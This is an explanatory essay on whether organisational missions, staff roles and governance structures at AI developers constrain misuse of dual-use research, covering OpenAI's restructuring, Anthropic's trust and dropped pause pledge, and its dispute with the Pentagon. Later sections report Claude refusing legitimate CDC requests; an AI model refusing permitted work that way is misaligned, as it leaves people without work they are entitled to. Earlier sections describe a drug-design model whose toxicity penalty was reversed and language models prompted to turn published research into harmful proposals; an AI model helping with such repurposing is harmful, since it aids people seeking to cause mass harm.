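# How organisational missions and staff roles constrain misuse of dual-use AI research

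## What is dual-use AI research, and what could hold back its misuse?

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but its methods, models or findings could also help someone who wants to cause serious harm. The term comes from biosecurity and from efforts to stop the spread of weapons, where the same technique may be useful to both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the problem to people who work only with computers. Their organisations usually have a stated mission and their jobs usually carry duties. Either might help prevent misuse, but the effect of each is hard to measure.

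The best-known case in AI began in 2020, when the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases, to talk about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try it with their own software. Their model designs new molecules and normally penalises any that it predicts to be toxic. They reversed the penalty and left the model running overnight. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and many new structures, but nobody made any of the molecules.

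People still disagree about how much this experiment proved. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of drug-design methods, argues that it showed how easily someone can redirect a model built for therapy, but not whether the molecules are toxic, since nobody synthesised or tested any. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that things possible in theory didn't work in practice. She thought new regulation premature on this evidence. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the feared threat "unreasonable" and said the world already has enough chemical agents. These objections are fair about weapons, but they don't change the fact that redirecting the model took one night and met no obstacle inside the company.

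The company had a benign purpose. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins (2022) wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve human health and had been "naive" about misuse. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about it until a disarmament conference raised the question. More encouragingly, Urbina and Ekins then grew uncomfortable with the results, wondered whether they had already been wrong to run the model, and decided not to refine the list further or test anything. The case doesn't show whether they stopped because of the company's purpose, their scientific training or ordinary conscience.

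### Misuse, accident and disputed use

Whether research is dual-use depends on what it could enable, not on what the researcher intends. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that lets a game character deceive players to sharpen their judgement. The same algorithm could be used to manipulate people outside the game. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) quotes a broad definition, research that "has the potential to be used for harm as well as for good", and it's hard to think of a useful discovery that this leaves out. Narrower definitions therefore require the potential harm to be "serious". Pannu, Bloomfield, MacKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, narrow the focus further. They want evaluators of biological models to look first for capabilities that could do large-scale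 harm to the public, such as starting a pandemic.

Misuse is the deliberate use of research to cause harm, or its use for a purpose its producers have forbidden. Advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, also count mistakes, ignorance and lack of expertise as unintentional misuse in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI, separates malicious use from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The narrower sense is more useful for asking how missions and staff roles constrain misuse, because someone who might do harm by mistake will generally welcome a checklist, while someone who intends harm will look for a way around it.

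Military use is hard to classify under this definition. If a developer sells a model to an armed force, which uses it to kill people within the agreed terms, many of the developer's staff may think this wrong. But the developer authorised the use, and calling it misuse would settle a political argument by definition, so it is sensible to treat it as an authorised but disputed use.

A weakness of that distinction is that leaders can change what they forbid. The same customer's use of the same software may break the rules in December and comply with them in January. Critics inside the organisation can then appeal to little except its stated purpose.

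### Insiders, outsiders and what they can take

An insider is an employee, contractor or executive who misuses access that the organisation gave them. An outsider is a person or group without such access who uses what the organisation published or sold, or what somebody stole from it. Either may want a method (a way of building or doing something), a model (the trained system) or a finding (a result, or knowledge of one).

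Most examples involving insiders come from criminal charges. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with taking confidential files about the data centres where the company trains AI (ABC News, *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*). In October 2026 they charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed sensitive research (The Tribune, *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*). The OpenAI engineer denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities* reports that a judge had doubts about holding him without evidence for a more serious charge.

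*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how outsiders could misuse published research, in which researchers got language models to turn constructive work from a range of fields into harmful proposals. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the press release for the international safety report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

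| | Insider | Outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Google engineer allegedly copies files on AI data centres (criminal charge) | Researchers prompt language models to turn published work into harmful proposals (test) |
| Model | Company scientists reverse their own drug-design model's toxicity penalty (demonstration) | Criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks (actual misuse) |
| Finding | OpenAI engineer allegedly records meetings about confidential research (criminal charge) | Reader learns from a paper that a drug-design model is easy to redirect (possibility) |

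Three of the six entries describe no harm to anyone. In the drug-design entry, the company approved the experiment and meant it as a warning, so it wasn't misuse, but the table includes it because a scientist with the same access and worse intentions could have done the same thing. The columns also overlap, because an insider who takes a method out of the organisation can pass it to any number of outsiders.

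### How a mission or a role could act

A mission is the purpose that an organisation states in its charter, corporate documents or public principles. It can matter before any research begins, because a company that advertises cures attracts people who want to find them. But this is a weak filter, since people also join for the salary, and an applicant who wants access for bad reasons will claim to support the mission at the interview.

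Inside the organisation, a mission can give leaders a reason to turn down a project or customer, and staff can quote it to them when they don't. This depends on someone raising the mission when the decision is made, and on leaders being willing to accept what they lose by refusing. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals case suggests a further limit. A mission states what to aim for, and people who sincerely aim to make medicines may never ask what else their tools could be used for.

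The law can reinforce an organisation's mission from outside. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. This duty leaves directors a good deal of discretion, and its wording matters less than who can sue to enforce it.

A professional role is a person's job together with the duties, permissions and trust attached to it. Duties make a particular person answerable. Chemists have the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a statement of responsible practice that members of an OPCW advisory board helped to write. Some duties carry penalties. A US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life-sciences research requires federally funded institutions to name a responsible official and train researchers every year. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain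 International Projects* (2026) lists up to five years without funding among the policy's sanctions.

A duty that people merely know about seems to do much less. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a field with obvious potential for harm. The researchers acknowledged dual use in 57% of the papers and reported a concrete countermeasure in 15%. Those who acknowledged dual use gave general defensive advice more often (in 52% of their papers, against 9% of the rest). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but in a sample this small that difference could be chance. The count may miss some countermeasures, since 43% of the papers came without code and some researchers may have withheld it as a precaution without saying so. Even so, about three-quarters of the 31 papers in which researchers acknowledged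 dual use reported no concrete countermeasure.

Access permissions are a cruder constraint than an organisation's mission, but they don't depend on staff having good intentions. A person's role determines which files, rooms and models they can access, and someone who can't access a model's trained parameters can't copy them.

A person's role affects how much other people trust them. A supplier may give a university chemist a tool that it would refuse to an anonymous customer. The OPCW's advisers list checks on identity and, where appropriate, on affiliation and purpose among the measures that sellers of AI chemistry tools could adopt. Urbina and his co-authors proposed a waiting list on which users would have their credentials checked before they got sensitive models, data or code. But the more access a role gives, the more its holder can misuse, and a dishonest employee is dangerous mainly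 because colleagues assume that person is honest.

### Why outsiders are harder to reach

Missions and roles constrain an organisation's members because it can take away their salary, their login, a good reference and perhaps their career. It has no such hold on a stranger who downloads a paper, but it can decide what to release and to whom. It can publish a method in full, in outline or not at all. It can keep a model on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and cut off customers who break its usage policy (the terms that state what the model may and may not do for them). Or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The organisation cannot undo an open-weight release, and afterwards it depends on the law and strangers' goodwill to prevent misuse.

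The drug-discovery team faced this choice on a small scale. Ekins later said in a talk that the Swiss laboratory that ran the conference reviewed and approved the manuscript, the researchers censored themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. All of them were acting in professional roles, and they could affect a would-be poisoner only by removing detail from a text. This could achieve only so much, because similar software was already freely available, and one company's restraint does not stop an outsider from using somebody else's release. This is presumably why the World Health Organization's framework for the life sciences, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises it, spreads responsibility across scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations.

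Constraints on insiders also help indirectly, by protecting a developer's decision to keep a model private. If an employee can steal the model, outsiders could still get it.

### What would count as a constraint working

A constraint works when it prevents a harmful act that would otherwise have happened, whether because someone refuses to do it, someone stops it, or the likely consequences deter someone. Whether the act would otherwise have happened is central to this test, but evidence rarely covers it.

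An engineer's refusal to build something on the grounds that the mission forbids it counts as a constraint only if somebody actually asked for the work and the employer did not give the job to another engineer. When an act is stopped, it matters how early that happened. OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder about two days after its installation, but prosecutors say that the engineer's computer held dozens of recordings from that September. Deterrence is the hardest to detect because it leaves no event to observe. It can be found only by comparison, for example between similar laboratories with and without a rule, or in one laboratory before and after a change.

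By this standard, the drug-discovery case provides little evidence. Urbina and Ekins refused to go further, but they had no use for a poison, so nothing suggests that they would otherwise have made one. The cuts to the paper are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because scientists normally publish their methods and here several people in professional roles departed from that habit because of the risk. Nobody knows whether the cuts prevented any harm.

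Collecting cases from the news can't settle the matter either, because those cases are a biased sample. A misuse becomes public when someone detects it and a prosecutor, a journalist or the organisation itself chooses to disclose it. Refusals mostly go unreported, and a person who considered misuse but decided against it has nothing to report. The public record therefore overstates how often constraints fail among the attempts that people notice. It also misses every attempt that nobody noticed, and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they handle privately.

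One known case at OpenAI gives some idea of the second gap. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reported that the company dismissed an employee after finding that they had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions across 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since 2023, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. Some of those accounts may belong to lucky guessers. The true number of cases could be one or several dozen, and the public record doesn't narrow it much.

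Public databases are also misleading because they mix demonstrations with actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which lists the drug-discovery experiment as *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022). A count of the monitor's entries would include this published warning alongside crimes.

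## Can anyone hold an AI organisation to its stated mission?

An organisation's mission mostly has to constrain its leaders, because they choose the research, the customers and the release dates. It does so only if someone else has the right to object and a way to enforce the objection. In the United States, who can do this depends on the organisation's legal form. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation that the charity controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with an unusual trust attached.

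### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners. Its founders write a purpose into its founding document, and its trustees (directors, if the charity is a corporation) must use its money and property for that purpose. They owe the charity legal duties of loyalty and care, which they breach if they knowingly let executives ignore the purpose. Trustees can refuse a project or dismiss the chief executive.

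If the whole board goes along with the executives, enforcement falls to the state's attorney general, its chief lawyer. Beneficiaries usually can't sue, often because nobody could list them all. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) accordingly identifies the beneficiaries whom the attorney general represents as "all of humanity". A second state can also have oversight. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes that office the main supervisor of charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state nonprofits.

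An attorney general can investigate, object to a transaction and go to court. But these offices have many other duties, and they tend to step in when a charity sells assets or changes its structure, because those events are visible. Charity law doesn't require a laboratory to tell anyone that it has started a dangerous research project. An employee who thinks the project violates the mission can write to the attorney general but normally has no right to sue.

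### What directors owe in a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' returns and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The courts apply a lenient test, under which directors meet this duty if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

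Suppose a board approves the sale of a biological design model, knowing that it might help a poisoner. The directors have done what the law requires if they read the risk assessment, had no stake in the deal and reached a decision that some sensible person could make. A person later harmed by the model could not sue them for failing to balance the interests involved, because directors owe the public no duty based on its interest in the company's stated benefit. The victim would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

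Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. Even if the shareholders win, the directors may not have to pay damages. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. If the directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise.

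The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. So the law gives the right to sue and the right to this information to shareholders, who presumably want their shares to rise in value. They could use the same provision to argue that a board had spent too much on safety, since their financial interests are among those the directors must balance.

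### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, so they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The mission still formally came first, but the organisation now depended on investors, above all Microsoft, and on employees whose pay included a claim on future profits.

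OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

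Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about missions than it looks, because the directors never publicly accused him of breaking OpenAI's mission, and a law firm's review for the company later attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Employees also complained in their letter that directors had told executives that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. If that account is right, both sides claimed to be serving the mission. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company, and their decision lasted less than a week.

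OpenAI then proposed a restructuring in which the charity would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI announced a different plan after the two pressed the company. Under this plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation and the charity would keep control. Jennings declared on 28 October 2025 that she did not object, and Bonta's memorandum is dated the day before. Several of the terms they obtained affect who decides what OpenAI releases.

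| Term | What it allows | Where it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charity's board appoints and removes the company's directors, through special Class N shares | The charity can replace a board that neglects the mission | Many of the same people can sit on both boards, though at least two of the charity's directors must stay off the company's within a year |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Directors can't set profit against safety, as ordinary public benefit law would let them | Directors have to judge which decisions are about safety |
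| The charity's safety and security committee can halt a release | It can stop a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds | No outsider can make the committee act |
| California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control or of the company's mission | The state has time to object | Ordinary decisions about research, customers and releases need no notice |

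California's version has some force as an agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, neither side can end the memorandum alone, and the attorney general can hire experts to review major transactions at the charity's expense. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires. But much of the protection lasts only while the charity holds its Class N shares, and the charity's own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and so require notice, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly list it.

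Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did overrule the business in November 2023, but it lost the dispute, which arguably supports his conclusion better than his own reason does. OpenAI's commercial commitments have grown since. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same restructuring OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and a company with bills of that size will find it expensive to hold a model back.

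### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and then profiting from the change, which they denied (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk also owns a competing AI company. Few people without a commercial interest could pay for years of litigation against OpenAI, so it may take someone like him to bring such a case.

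In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in Musk's case against OpenAI, some of it about the 2023 dismissal. The jury's verdict was only advisory because Musk was relying on equity, the branch of law that covers trusts and the return of unjust gains, where the judge makes the final decision. Jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued within the three-year limit. If he had not, they were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken any trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late.

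On 18 May, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had known about the company's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), and no court has decided whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

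The time limit for suing makes it particularly hard to enforce a mission, because organisations usually drift from their purposes in small steps. A donor who sues at the first step has little evidence, but if the donor waits until the change is obvious, a defendant can argue that the time limit began with the early steps.

Musk's lawyers said he would appeal. American litigants normally have to wait for the whole case to end before they can appeal, and other parts of this one were still pending, including antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May, his lawyers therefore asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had rejected. A Chinese-language analysis published some months later, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, found that she had not granted the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. At the end of November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio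 de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. His prospects don't look good, because what he knew and when is a question of fact, and DW (2026) quoted the judge as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

A settlement might end the dispute before the courts answer the question about the mission. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge as mediator (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* gives the terms of the order). Musk's companies have another trial against OpenAI in Texas on 15 March 2027, but it concerns competition between chatbots.

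### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no parent charity, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has supplemented its directors' ordinary duties with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out what the trust can do. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits. This stock generally lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, but it gives them no other vote in matters that go to stockholders generally. The directors they choose, not the trustees, decide whether to release a model, under the same lenient legal test as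 any other director of a public benefit corporation.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees can therefore count on three votes and will probably need the founders' agreement for a fourth.

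Once the offering is complete, the founders' power will rest on a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that until then the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

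So far, the trust is known to have used its power only to choose directors. That may be all its designers wanted, since the possibility of removal could make directors more careful, but that effect is hard to see from outside. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold the company to account on AI safety only to a limited extent.

A public listing may do more for outside enforcement than the trust does. Press reports put Anthropic's possible value between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. While the company is private, shareholders need 2% of it, or at least $30 billion of stock, to sue over the balancing duty. After a listing, they need only $2 million of stock. Many funds and some individuals could meet that threshold, but they would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the board's decision.

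### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic also tied safeguards to its models' capabilities and pledged to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Two of the policy's main concerns were whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and whether a thief could steal the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

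The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, those rivals, which may take fewer precautions, will build the dangerous models anyway, and the careful developer will lose whatever influence it had over the technology. Anthropic has since made a similar argument. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other companies do, but it thinks slowing development is useful only if the whole industry does it.

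One objection is that leading developers nearly always have a competitor close behind, so a pause that depends on a comfortable lead will rarely happen. It is also least likely in a tight race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Mowshowitz made a related complaint that Anthropic's share filing played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the filing, but the company had not stopped making such sacrifices altogether, because it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026 over limits on military use of its models.

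None of the arrangements around Anthropic's mission stopped the company from rewriting its pledge. The pledge was company policy, not part of the certificate of incorporation, so shareholders did not have to approve the change. The trust already existed at the time. A lawsuit would have had little chance, because a director could sincerely believe that staying at the frontier serves humanity better than pausing, and the legal test is only whether a sensible person might agree. The mission is part of the difficulty because it is broad enough to justify either pausing or carrying on.

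### Time and scrutiny against competition

These structures can be worth defending if they slow a determined company down and make it explain itself, even if they can't stop it. The best evidence is the review of OpenAI's restructuring, which took more than a year and ended with the charity in control of the business. Under the original proposal, the charity would have lost that control, so comparing the proposal with the outcome comes close to a proper before-and-after comparison. However, the account of why OpenAI changed its plan comes from one of the offices that claim credit for the change, and the company was also facing Musk's lawsuit at the time.

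Scrutiny has some value even when enforcement fails. OpenAI's founders testified under oath about their intentions in Musk's trial, and Anthropic's filing disclosed to investors and the public how the trust works. These disclosures give employees and journalists more to hold the companies to.

The opposing view is that these structures fail as soon as the mission becomes expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test for Anthropic would come then. The two clearest examples so far support this view. OpenAI's directors backed down when staff and investors threatened to leave, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because rivals might overtake it.

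An enforcer's success probably depends most on whether it needs the cooperation of the people it is trying to restrain. OpenAI's board needed the company's staff and investors in 2023, because without them it would have had nothing left to govern. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, but any board they elect will depend on its employees and investors. An attorney general does not depend on them, which may be why the most successful intervention came from that office.

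Even attorneys general bargain for things other than an organisation's mission. Bonta's memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to California's jobs and tax revenue, and its first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. Both offices also concentrated on who controls OpenAI, and their terms do not require it to tell either of them when it takes on a new customer or relaxes a rule about what customers may do.

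## Does a mission decide what customers may do with the models?

The attorneys general who bargained over OpenAI's charity let the company decide how to deal with its customers. Developers normally set rules for customers in a usage policy, which they often present as following from their mission. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its two remaining restrictions on military customers. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of the negotiation public.

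### How a purpose becomes a refusal

A mission affects customers only after staff turn it into specific rules and technical controls. Executives decide which uses conflict with the mission and prohibit them in a usage policy. Lawyers include that policy in customer contracts. Engineers train the model to refuse certain requests or add filters that block them, and the company may cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

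Executives have a lot of freedom when they write the usage policy, because a mission such as benefiting humanity doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. Two companies with nearly identical missions can write opposite rules, and one company can reverse its rules without changing its mission, as Google did when it withdrew its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a restriction out of its contract, and the developer can enforce the remaining restrictions only if it finds out about breaches. The model itself may refuse an honest researcher or help someone who lies, because it usually can't check who is asking or why.

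The protections on Claude illustrate most of these problems. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the commercial version combines training, safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, and the usage policy. The Department used its own version, Claude Gov, under a looser policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Claude Gov's monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Lin called the restrictions on the Department, which covered the uses that worried Anthropic most, "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

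The commercial safeguards caused the opposite problem in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards were not designed for its work. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers later cited the episode as evidence that Claude was unreliable.

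### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage restrictions already applied then, and the Department had still given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

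The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department wanted itself and its contractors to be free to use Claude for "all lawful uses", with no other restriction. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

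Most of Anthropic's argument was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and the company feared that Claude might gather far more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A better model could remove the concern about reliability, leaving Anthropic with little except its purpose to justify the ban on autonomous weapons, though its argument about gaps in surveillance law would still stand.

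Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

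Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

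The mission did constrain Anthropic here, if the test is whether leaders will accept a loss. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. However, the refusal also brought some benefits. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards fell behind. The same leaders made both decisions under the same mission, so the mission alone can't explain why they kept one limit and abandoned the other. One difference is that Anthropic risked losing particular customers by keeping the military limits, whereas it might have lost its place at the frontier by keeping the pledge.

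### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude risky suppliers from their contracts. According to Lin, the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

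The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. The lawyers also conceded that contractors could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department separately told them not to.

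On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising the Department's position in the press. Her order (Lin, 2026) left the Department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means.

On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the challenge. The three judges' order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), calls Anthropic's refusal "the impetus for the determination". But the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a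 war, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They sped up the case because they expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm.

Lin's final ruling on 27 August largely favoured Anthropic. The government had based its entire rationale on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government had since conceded that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on the Department's systems. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here". She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and permanently barred the government from carrying out the measures.

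Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. The judges considered much of the same history but applied a different law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explain the majority's reasoning.

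| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic change the model? | Not once it was running, and the Department tests each new one | It trains the model and could in theory push updates |
| Claude's refusals at the CDC | A problem with the commercial version, promptly addressed | Evidence that Claude might not cooperate during an operation |
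| Anthropic's comments on a military operation | An executive asked a question, and Anthropic tried to stop nothing | Evidence that Anthropic might object to an operation |
| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The D.C. ruling is awkward for any developer that builds its principles into its products. A usage policy actually stops someone when the model refuses a request, and the majority treated such refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier, whatever its intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, would have required malice under FASCSA too.

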